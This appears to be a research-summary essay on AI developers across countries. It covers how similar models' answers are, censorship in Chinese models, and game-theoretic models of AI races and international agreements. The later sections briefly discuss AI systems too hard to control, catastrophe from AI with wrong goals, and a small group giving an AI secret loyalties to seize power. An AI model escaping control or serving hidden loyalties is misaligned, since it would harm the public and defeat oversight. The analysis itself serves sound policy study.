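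Evolutionary methods create many variants, test them, keep the best and repeat. Sakana AI in Tokyo has used them to combine a Japanese language model with English-language mathematics models, producing a Japanese model with strong mathematical skills. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to write changes to a computer program and an automatic test to choose among them. In 2025 it found a way to multiply certain 4-by-4 tables of numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method previously known for such tables, which dated from 1969. Both projects depend on ordinary language models, so they are more a new way of using the dominant technology than a replacement for it.

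China has unusual projects too. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences built SpikingBrain, a model whose artificial neurons stay inactive unless their input is strong enough, and trained it on Chinese MetaX chips. The project fits Hooker's argument that different hardware and different methods are linked, although the team started from an existing Qwen model. Google, the American start-up Inception and China's Ant Group are all exploring text diffusion.

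| Developer | Location | Main source of money | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Paris | Private investors | $1.03 billion, March 2026 |
| World Labs (models of three-dimensional spaces) | California | Private investors | $1 billion, February 2026 |
| Sakana AI | Tokyo | Private investors | About $135 million, November 2025 |
| LawZero | Montreal | Philanthropy | About $30 million at launch, June 2025 |
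| SpikingBrain | Beijing | Chinese state | Not published |
| AlphaEvolve | London | Google | Not published |

These sums are small by frontier standards. At the rate OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026, LawZero's launch funding would last a little over five hours and AMI Labs' $1.03 billion about a week. That neither has produced a frontier model is therefore weak evidence against their ideas.

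A developer's country says little about whether it will try an unusual approach, since similar alternatives appear in the United States, China, Europe, Canada and Japan. The type of funder seems to matter somewhat more. LawZero, the project furthest from a commercial product, relies on donations, and the companies in Klinger and colleagues' data did narrower research on average. But private investors put more than thirty times as much money into AMI Labs as LawZero had at launch, even though AMI's chief executive warned that products could take years. LeCun's reputation and the investors' willingness to wait probably explain that investment better than their nationality or their desire for profit.

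## Do models from different countries answer and judge differently?

Developers who use similar methods could still produce different models, because they choose their own training data, raters and rules. To test this, some researchers give many models the same open-ended request and measure how similar the answers are. Others compare the models' moral and political judgements with each other or with people's. The developer's country seems to make little difference to most answers but a large difference to some political ones.

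### How to measure similarity

The usual measure of similarity between texts starts with an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity compares those directions by multiplying the matching numbers in two vectors, adding up the products, and dividing by the lengths of both vectors. A result of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a result near 0 means the texts have little in common.

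Suppose an embedding used only two numbers and gave "time is a river" the vector (3, 4), "time is a stream" (4, 3) and "time is a weaver" (5, 0). Each vector has length 5, so river and stream score (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while river and weaver score (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.6.

A similarity score is informative only when compared with a baseline, and researchers disagree about which baseline to use. A score of 0.8 does not mean that two answers share 80 percent of their words or ideas. Two answers to the same question share a topic and often a format, so they score far higher than two unrelated texts, even if they make opposite points.

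Embeddings also miss much of what readers notice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated 90 pairs of answers. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but the raters gave it only 2 out of 5 for overall similarity because the answers differed in content, length and layout. Across all pairs, embedding scores correlated at 0.42 with people's judgements of similarity in meaning, while scores from a sentence-by-sentence comparison correlated at 0.61.

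### The "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known evidence that models give similar answers is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). It tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto for a social media page, based on requests people had made to a chatbot. Each model answered every request 50 times. Among the 25 models the paper describes in detail, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

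DeepSeek-V3 had a similarity score of 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, so it was almost as close to an American model as to another Chinese one. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

Jiang and colleagues reported a baseline of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that almost anything would look similar compared with that baseline. They collected pairs of answers that gave clearly different ideas in response to the same request, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The bottom of Jiang and colleagues' range is therefore about what different ideas would produce. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8,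 which Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence.

Part of the effect remained under this stricter test. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

The two teams also disagree about the original study's main example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described the answers as forming two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 American models and found a river in 80.5 percent of the answers and a weaver in 13.6 percent, along with pickpockets, glaciers, trains and many rarer comparisons. Rivers still dominated, but time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer's team tried. The team also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so users can get some variety back from existing models.

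### Comparing models with people

Neither team collected human answers, but *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) includes them for 390 questions in 13 languages. About three volunteers answered each question, and 23 open-weight models then answered it 50 times each. The models come from five families: Google's Gemma and the Allen Institute's OLMo from the United States, Alibaba's Qwen from China, Mistral from France, and Cohere's Aya from Canada. The study therefore also tests whether models from outside the United States and China add variety.

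| Answers compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model, asked repeatedly | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Switching to a different model closes a little over half of the gap in similarity between one model's repeated answers and two people's independent answers. Even with French and Canadian models included, every pairing of the five families had an average similarity of at least 0.717, which is still above the figure for people. Mistral's models gave relatively varied answers when asked the same question repeatedly, but so did the American OLMo models. Aya, which Cohere trained specifically for many languages, gave less varied answers.

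Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models, but the models also translated poorly into Basque. Models tended to repeat themselves more, relative to people, in the languages they handled well. Some of the smallest models looked varied only because their answers in languages other than English were incoherent. If skill causes repetition, which Davey and colleagues don't claim, making a model fluent in a neglected language will also make its answers in that language more uniform.

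The comparison with people has some weaknesses. The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', which could affect the scores. Davey and colleagues found that length made little difference across repeated answers from a single model, but they did not check this across different models. Ten of the 13 languages are European, and none comes from South Asia or Africa. The study also left out closed models, including all those at the American frontier.

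### Similar content in different words

Qiu and colleagues compared 18 models, all American or Chinese, using 25 measures of similarity in content, wording, grammar, layout and style. They put every measure on a common scale, where 1 means two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and 0 means they differ as much as randomly chosen answers.

For embeddings, the average distance (1 minus the similarity) was 0.101 between answers from the same model, 0.176 between answers from different models and 0.895 between random answers. The score is therefore (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.91. The score was only 0.34 for overlapping words and phrases, and 0.10 for the way answers end. Models thus tend to express similar content in different words, with their own habits for opening and closing an answer, and these differences in style do little to ease concerns about a narrowing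 of ideas.

Differences in form can still matter, especially in stories. The Arabic proverb "He who does not know a falcon will roast it" has much the same lesson as the English one about never missing the water until the well runs dry, but falcons signify prestige in Arab culture. For *Same Lesson, Different Story*, Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026) had four small models from the United States, China and France write stories based on 414 proverbs, in 15 languages altogether. When a model worked from a translated proverb, the lesson mostly survived, but the characters who acted and held power changed. The four models' stories were also very similar. A high similarity score can therefore hide the loss of details that tie a story to a particular culture.

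It is less clear whether models are growing more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. When models were asked to invent original uses for common objects, such as a shoe, the average distance between answers from different providers fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to less than 0.40 among the latest. On ordinary open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32.

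Qiu and colleagues also found that embedding distance fell 10 percent from 2024 to 2026. But their sentence-by-sentence measure rose 9.6 percent, and models moved further apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. The same models individually became more repetitive on 17 of 22 measures. A person who always uses one chatbot may therefore be getting less variety, even if variety across the market hasn't fallen.

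These studies do not test whether models make the same mistakes, which is the main concern about algorithmic monoculture. Two models that both compare time to a river could still disagree about which loan application to reject.

### General moral questions

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models share the values of people in their developers' countries. They gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires, in English and in Chinese. One has 36 statements about moral intuitions, for example that children should learn loyalty to their country. The other has 19 questions from the World Values Survey, which ask for a rating from 1 to 10 of how justifiable acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are.

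Each model answered every question 20 times under each set of conditions. Haslett and colleagues compared each model's average ratings with those of real respondents, about 500 from each country for the first questionnaire and more than 2,300 from each for the second. After correcting for any general tendency to give high or low scores, they again used cosine similarity, this time to compare lists of ratings.

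The models resembled American respondents more than Chinese ones on both questionnaires, wherever their developers were based. On the World Values Survey questions, their average similarity to Chinese respondents was 0.30 lower than to Americans. This gap was nearly as large for Chinese models (about 0.285) as for American ones (about 0.315). On the other questionnaire, the developer's country made no detectable difference. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, reduced the American tilt only slightly.

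Much of the tilt came from a few subjects. The models and the American respondents considered homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable, and corporal punishment less justifiable, than the Chinese respondents did. They also agreed more strongly with statements about caring for others. On average, the Chinese models were slightly more permissive about homosexuality than the American models.

This is some of the evidence needed to extend the argument about Western bias to Chinese models. But it covers personal morality and only two populations, so it doesn't show whose values the models would match compared with, say, Nigerians or Brazilians. The moral intuitions questionnaire also separates the two populations poorly. The average Chinese answer was slightly closer to individual Americans than to other Chinese people, although all 20 models leaned further towards Americans than the average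 Chinese answer did.

The choice of questions matters too. The World Values Survey has no Chinese answers to some questions about security and political systems, and Haslett and colleagues used only its section on ethics. Five models refused to answer some of the ethics questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable, and were left out of the main analysis of that survey.

### Descriptions of political figures

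A model's answers to a questionnaire may not match what it writes in ordinary use, so Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) used a less direct method in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*. In late 2024, they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in as many of the UN's six official languages as each model supported. Each model then rated, in a new conversation, how favourable its own descriptions were. For example, they asked a model about Edward Snowden, who leaked American surveillance secrets, and then asked it what the writer of that answer probably thought of him. Each score therefore depends on both what the model wrote and how it interpreted that text.

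Buyl and colleagues compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because both the language and the developer's country differ in this comparison, it can't show how much each contributes to the difference in results.

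Models from outside the US and China were among the clearest outliers. The models differed mainly along a scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, was near the progressive end when answering in French and Spanish. Jais, from the United Arab Emirates, and Silma, from Saudi Arabia, were at the conservative end. These models added political variety, although they were small and far from the frontier.

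Models from the same country also differed. Compared with xAI's Grok, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with inclusion and sustainability, and less favourable to advocates of national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Among Chinese models answering in Chinese, Baidu's was more favourable to figures who support China and Russia, and Alibaba's to those who support the United States and Europe. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu mainly serves the Chinese market, while Alibaba also wants users abroad.

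### Censorship and propaganda

The largest differences between countries concern Chinese politics. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions on the subject, each 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom the Chinese government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

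The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and other models was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so Chinese models' refusals don't just reflect general caution or lack of ability. All models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the gap between the two groups of models.

Regulation is the likely explanation. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI in China to uphold "core socialist values", and developers must pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, was the only one that predated the rules. Pan and Xu caution that its academic origins could also explain its low number of refusals.

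*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran a more controlled test, changing only whether the same political request was set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They also reacted more to requests for help in organising people than to criticism of the government, and often refused to help organise even peaceful pro-government rallies. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors tolerate some criticism but suppress posts that could help people act together.

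The extra refusals about China also appeared in open-weight models. A ministry in another country that downloads one may therefore get some of the restrictions with it, even if it runs the model on its own computers and sends no data to China.

Some newer models lack a strong filter of this kind. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested how 19 models handled political claims that could serve influence campaigns. For ten of them, willingness to help fell by less than 10 percentage points when the claims were critical of China instead of benign. Censorship still explained part of the results for models from two Chinese developers.

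Users who would notice a refusal may not notice a slanted answer. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned news stories into 1,200 general questions with no names or places, for example about the social effects of layoffs. They put these to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in three written forms. GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained any trace of Chinese state propaganda or a negative framing of the United States.

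| Language of the question | Propaganda: R1 | Propaganda: o3-mini | Anti-US framing: R1 | Anti-US framing: o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 6.8% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Traditional Chinese | 2.4% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 0% |
| English | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0% |

Whether an answer contained propaganda depended more on the language than on the developer's country. The American model gave 58 propaganda answers in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, while the Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, gave only one in English. Anti-American framing appeared only in DeepSeek-R1's answers, mostly those about domestic politics and international relations.

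The study compared just one model from each country, and the judge came from the same company as one of them. One human annotator checked small samples and agreed with the judge at least 93 percent of the time. In Simplified Chinese, the two models differed by only 24 answers out of 1,200, so other questions might have given a noticeably different gap.

### How both sets of results can hold

These studies gave the models different tasks, and the developer's country affects some tasks much more than others.

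| Task | Effect of the developer's country |
|---|---|
| Short creative or practical texts | Little visible effect |
| General moral questions | Very small |
| General questions based on the news | Small for propaganda, clearer for anti-US framing, and almost none in English |
| Descriptions of political figures | Clear, but hard to separate from language |
| Sensitive questions about Chinese politics | Large for many models |

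A Chinese developer can train a model to avoid a list of political topics while leaving most of its general outlook from pre-training unchanged. This would hardly affect the model's answers about divorce or its slogans for iPhone cases. An average similarity score can hide large differences on rare topics. If two models had a similarity of 0.75 on 95 percent of requests and 0.30 on the other 5 percent, their average would be about 0.73.

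The same model can also give different political answers in different languages. People who write in English to an American and a Chinese model may see little difference unless they ask about China, so comparisons that use only English probably understate how differently models treat political subjects.

Most of the tested models are well behind today's. Jiang and colleagues' examples come from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and several of Pan and Xu's models date from 2023. The newest models in Haslett and colleagues' study, such as Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2, came out in mid-2025. The studies from 2026 suggest that newer models still produce similar content and refusals about China. The findings on values are less certain to hold, because a new round of post-training could change many of a model's answers to moral questions.

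### Shared data

Haslett and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of the text on the web is in English. This could give models from every country a similar starting point.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) looked for the stage of training at which a model's answers to the same request become similar. They used OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two sets of models whose developer publishes versions from each stage of post-training. The answers were already very similar after the first stage, which teaches the model to follow instructions, and later stages made them only slightly more similar.

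They then carried out the first stage themselves on a small Llama model that had only been pre-trained. They used about 1,000 examples, 30 of them metaphors on other subjects. The trained model still preferred to compare time to a river, although none of the examples did.

Next they added a single metaphor for each of five topics, including time. When the new example used the comparison that the model already used most often, that comparison appeared in 48 to 92 percent of answers, depending on the topic. When the example compared time to a sandwich, the model didn't adopt the comparison and still most often compared time to a river. It started to use the odd metaphor only after the researchers had included it five to seven times.

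This suggests that pre-training creates many of the shared preferences and that post-training mainly brings them out. A developer in a new country that pre-trains on the same web pages will probably get many of the same preferences. To avoid this, it would need a large amount of different text, such as national archives, broadcasts or books that are not online. However, Fortier and colleagues tested only five metaphors on one small model, and their repetition experiment shows that intensive post-training can introduce new ideas. They also could not predict a model's favourite metaphor from phrase counts in the training data alone.

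### Distillation

Distillation may also make models more alike. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, and a DeepSeek model has sometimes identified itself as GPT-4. Haslett and colleagues suggest that a model trained on another model's outputs could pick up its values as well as its skills, which would help explain why Chinese models resemble American respondents.

The evidence for this is mostly circumstantial. Patel and colleagues could not separate the effects of distillation from those of shared data or training techniques. Distillation also cannot explain why the original American models lean towards American values, or why a model shows strong preferences before any post-training. Jiang and colleagues also mention a less deliberate route, in which text written by AI models gets into other developers' training data. As people publish more of this text, developers that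 never distil a rival's model may still train on its answers.

A new developer that distils a leading model to catch up therefore risks making its own model more like that one. It could limit this by distilling only for mathematics and programming, and using its own data for advice, history and politics. It would still have to pay people to write or rate answers on those subjects.

### Similar post-training

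Developers in many countries train their assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless. Haslett and colleagues think the emphasis on avoiding harm may explain why models agree so strongly with statements about caring for others. People disagree about what counts as harm, as the answers on corporal punishment show, so the principle is less neutral than it sounds.

Post-training can also bring different models closer together. Qiu and colleagues followed OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 through the same three stages as Fortier and colleagues. The average embedding distance between the two fell from 0.252 after the first stage to 0.172 after the second, in which the models learn from preferences between answers, and to 0.164 after the third. Fortier and colleagues found only small changes after the first stage, but they measured how much each model repeats itself rather than how much the models differ from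 each other. The Allen Institute made both sets of models, so models from independent developers might converge less.

Of the three causes, post-training is the easiest for a new developer to change. The developer can hire raters from its own country, write its own rules and decide which subjects need several points of view. Refusals in Chinese models suggest that such choices can have large effects. Silma also differed sharply from Google's Gemini in its treatment of political figures, even though its Saudi developer built it on Google's Gemma. A country may therefore be able to change a model's political judgements without training one from scratch.

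Buyl and colleagues argue that governments may have reason to support home-grown models that reflect local views, and that regulators should try to prevent a few models from dominating. But a local model may reflect the views of a country's government more than those of its people, so a new centre could add forbidden subjects as well as new perspectives. Users would be better off if they could still choose other models. Someone who gets a false answer about Liu Xiaobo from one model, for example, can now ask another.

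## Would more independent developers make AI safer or more dangerous?

People who can choose between several models have some protection against the faults of any one of them. The most serious objection to adding frontier developers is that each new one joins a race, and racing can make all of them less careful. If this causes an accident that nobody can contain, it will also harm people who never used the technology.

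### How extra racers reduce safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

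In the simplest case, µ is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster, and no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by one percentage point then raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, however many rivals it has. The added risk matters only if that team wins, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five. More rivals therefore make the added risk less likely to matter, while the gain from lowering safety stays the same. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five, each chooses 1/5, and the chance is 80 percent.

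More generally, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is their "enmity", from 0 (they don't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). If µ is at least *en*, the teams take full precautions. When µ is 1, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 50 percent to zero with two teams and from 80 to 60 percent with five. A newcomer whose success the others would accept may therefore add less danger than one they fear, although the model assumes the same enmity between every pair of teams.

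A larger µ means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. With enmity at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| µ | Teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
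| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Adding more teams usually raises the risk. It lowers the risk when winning depends heavily on skill and each team knows only its own skill level. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins when it is one of five teams.

Knowing more about rivals can also raise the risk. When skill is public, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead, because a close rival could overtake it if it took more. The average lead shrinks from a third of the range of skill with two teams to a sixth with five. But this model assumes that even the smallest lead wins the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that races decided by such small leads are usually more dangerous. It also finds that information can lower the risk, because states may discover that they are far apart and compete less.

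The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model also choose their safety levels once and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high enough, permanent racing is no longer a stable outcome, and each firm holds back as long as the other does. Secrecy undermines this restraint because a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Information about a rival's progress may therefore be necessary for lasting restraint, even though it is dangerous in a one-off race.

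Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a scenario in which companies compete for commercial leadership while AI advances from automating programming to surpassing the best human scientists. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. These figures are not forecasts, since Gan assumed the 75 percent and fitted the model to it. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. The model keeps the total danger at any given pace the same, so the risk rises only because companies move faster when there are more of them.

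In the same scenario, a common rule matters more than the number of companies. If all three had to follow the pace that best served their joint interests, the risk would fall from 75 to 6 percent, though the same progress would take 69 months instead of 18. If only one company slowed to that pace, it would achieve only 27 percent of the reduction. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model.

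### One mistaken actor is enough

Adding developers can increase the danger even if they are not rivals. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers actors who all want the common good but judge independently what would serve it. Suppose that each of N developers could publish a model that would help people make biological weapons, and that each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that publication would do more good than harm. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95ᴺ, which is 10 percent with two developers, 23 percent with five and 40 percent with ten.

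One of their historical examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept it secret. Then the staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

The arithmetic assumes that developers' errors are independent. Developers who rely on the same evidence will tend to make the same mistakes, so each additional developer adds less risk. Actors who understand the problem can also compensate by demanding stronger evidence before they act, and raising that standard as the number of actors grows. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise objects to treating the curse as a flaw that affects every group of agents.

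A newcomer also adds less risk when the field is already large. A third actor raises the chance of disaster from 10 to 14 percent, and an eleventh raises it from 40 to 43 percent. But if the US government can stop any American company, as it stopped Anthropic in June 2026, the number of governments with such a veto may matter more than the number of companies. In that case, a developer in a new country would add more risk of this kind than another one in California.

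Theft creates a similar problem, because a thief needs to succeed against only one of the projects that hold a dangerous model. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider perfect security impossible, since spies can bribe staff or exploit their mistakes and ideology. Even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, leaked secrets to the Soviet Union. Isolating computers and watching staff closely is expensive and may put off talented people. A small newcomer would need much the same protection as OpenAI but have far less money to pay for it. But if its models were a year behind, a leading developer would gain little by stealing them.

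### What newcomers could add

Two developers are not safe either. In the simplest case of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk is zero with one team and 50 percent with two. A contest between two hostile powers may be especially intense, because each cares about its lead over the other. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents a country's security as its own AI capability minus its opponent's, with the opponent's weighted by the strength of the rivalry. In that model, a country that pauses for safety becomes less secure if its opponent continues. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the United States and China as two equal racers who would share any catastrophe. These models are good evidence that a duopoly can be dangerous, but they give no reason to think a third racer would reduce the danger.

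There are better arguments for newcomers. A third centre close enough behind the leaders to respond could limit one government's or company's power over everyone else. It would also be another independent attempt to find a way to keep AI under control. Rivals also have the skill and motive to expose each other's failures, but useful scrutiny doesn't require a frontier model, which weakens this argument. Amazon found the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards without being a frontier leader, and the British and American government testers don't build frontier models.

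Developers might be less eager to rush a release if their systems differed more. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can each release a possibly unsafe system now or test it first. Releasing first is most valuable if both systems turn out to be safe, because the early company then takes customers from a viable competitor. Similar systems tend to be safe or unsafe together, so similarity makes releasing early more tempting. Similarity can also cause the opposite problem, in which each company waits for the other to take the risk and learns from the result.

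A newcomer could also be deliberately slow. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that extra firms shift an industry's resources from safety to speed, but that "cautious public entry" can help in some circumstances. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three work, a government project that put safety first could encourage private competitors to be more careful. In the model, companies slow down when a rival credibly commits to doing so. A public laboratory that ministers later pushed to catch up would lose that credibility and become another competitor in the race. An alternative to adding developers, in the model, is to give existing companies more resources. When there are few companies, this can lower the risk because each then has enough for both speed and safety.

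### One Western project or several

Some people propose merging the leading Western developers instead of adding more. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare having a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) with having several competing ones. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

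A merger would end the race between Western companies, although regulation could also moderate that race, and companies sometimes compete to look safer. The effect on the race with China is unclear. The United States could gain a longer lead by pooling its chips, which would give it more time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might pool its chips too, bureaucracy might slow the American project, and politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to support a pause.

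The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with, but it would attract earlier and more serious attacks.

The effect on concentration of power is clearer. A single project would have no Western competitor able to expose misconduct, less reason to sell its best systems widely, and closer ties to the US government. A small group could then more easily give the AI secret loyalties or use it to seize control of the country.

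Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stress that the answer is very unclear. They say they could be wrong if several projects proved impossible to secure, regulation failed to restrain them, China was unable to speed up, or someone designed a single project with reliable checks on its power. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, but accept that a large enough risk could outweigh the danger of concentrated power. This is probably the most important objection, since anyone who found Gan's 75 percent plausible would have good reason to favour fewer competing projects.

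Hadshar and Davidson think good governance matters more than the number of projects. A single project could do only the pre-training and safety testing, then let many companies adapt and sell its models. Several projects could be required to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. But now that the US government reviews frontier models before release, having several American companies no longer guarantees several independent centres of power.

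### From companies to countries

Countries face the same temptation to cut corners as companies, because it arises whenever rivals gain by finishing first. Fudenberg and Koh think that their results might apply to the United States and China. The remedies are harder to apply to countries, because nobody can impose the same limit on both Washington and Beijing, as a government can on all the companies in its territory. Customers may also reward a company for being safer, while a country that fears military defeat may see little benefit in a safer but slower programme.

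By contrast, a new developer is a stronger check on power if it is in another country. The US government would find a French company harder to control than a third American one, provided the French company could get chips without American permission.

The danger also depends on how far behind the newcomer is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses when states use a new technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* suggests that being behind can also make a developer less careful. A newcomer may therefore be most dangerous when it is desperate because it is behind but still close enough to hope to win.

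### Agreements between two parties or many

Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States and China could agree not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. Those who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on these assumptions, a state close to success would invite attack from nuclear-armed rivals. The sudden progress needed for such an advantage would also make the AI especially hard to control. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions. Both states should therefore prefer that nobody builds it.

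This would make the contest a "trust dilemma", in which each side wants to hold back if the other does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* instead models the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back with probability *p* gets 10*p* on average from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent, so even quite unreliable verification could be enough.

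The result depends heavily on those payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, *p* would have to be above 50 percent. A government confident of controlling superintelligence might value winning more than mutual restraint, which would make the contest a prisoner's dilemma after all.

More parties make the required trust harder to achieve. Suppose that a single racer is enough to ruin the agreement, and that each party keeps its word independently with the same probability. Each must then be at least this reliable for holding back to be the better choice:

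| Parties | If mutual restraint is worth 10 | If mutual restraint is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% |
| 6 | 64% | 87% |
| 10 | 78% | 93% |

More parties also make a treaty easier to block. If every party must ratify it and each has an independent 5 percent chance of mistakenly refusing, a treaty with ten parties will fail about 40 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse.

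Inspections can reveal military secrets as well as violations. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who identify this as the main obstacle to arms control. If more countries join an agreement, more governments might learn those secrets, although a shared inspectorate could limit this risk by reporting only whether each country was complying.

Verification works best when a technology's military uses are easy to tell apart from its civilian ones and the technology has not spread through the economy. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general fails both tests. But they expect a superintelligence project to need data centres so large that satellites could spot them, and they suggest adding independent auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring built into chips. They concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites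 or do it with much less computation. Kimi K2 Thinking suggests that developers following the leaders, at least, can train with much less computation. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, also describes traditional arms control as a poor fit for AGI.

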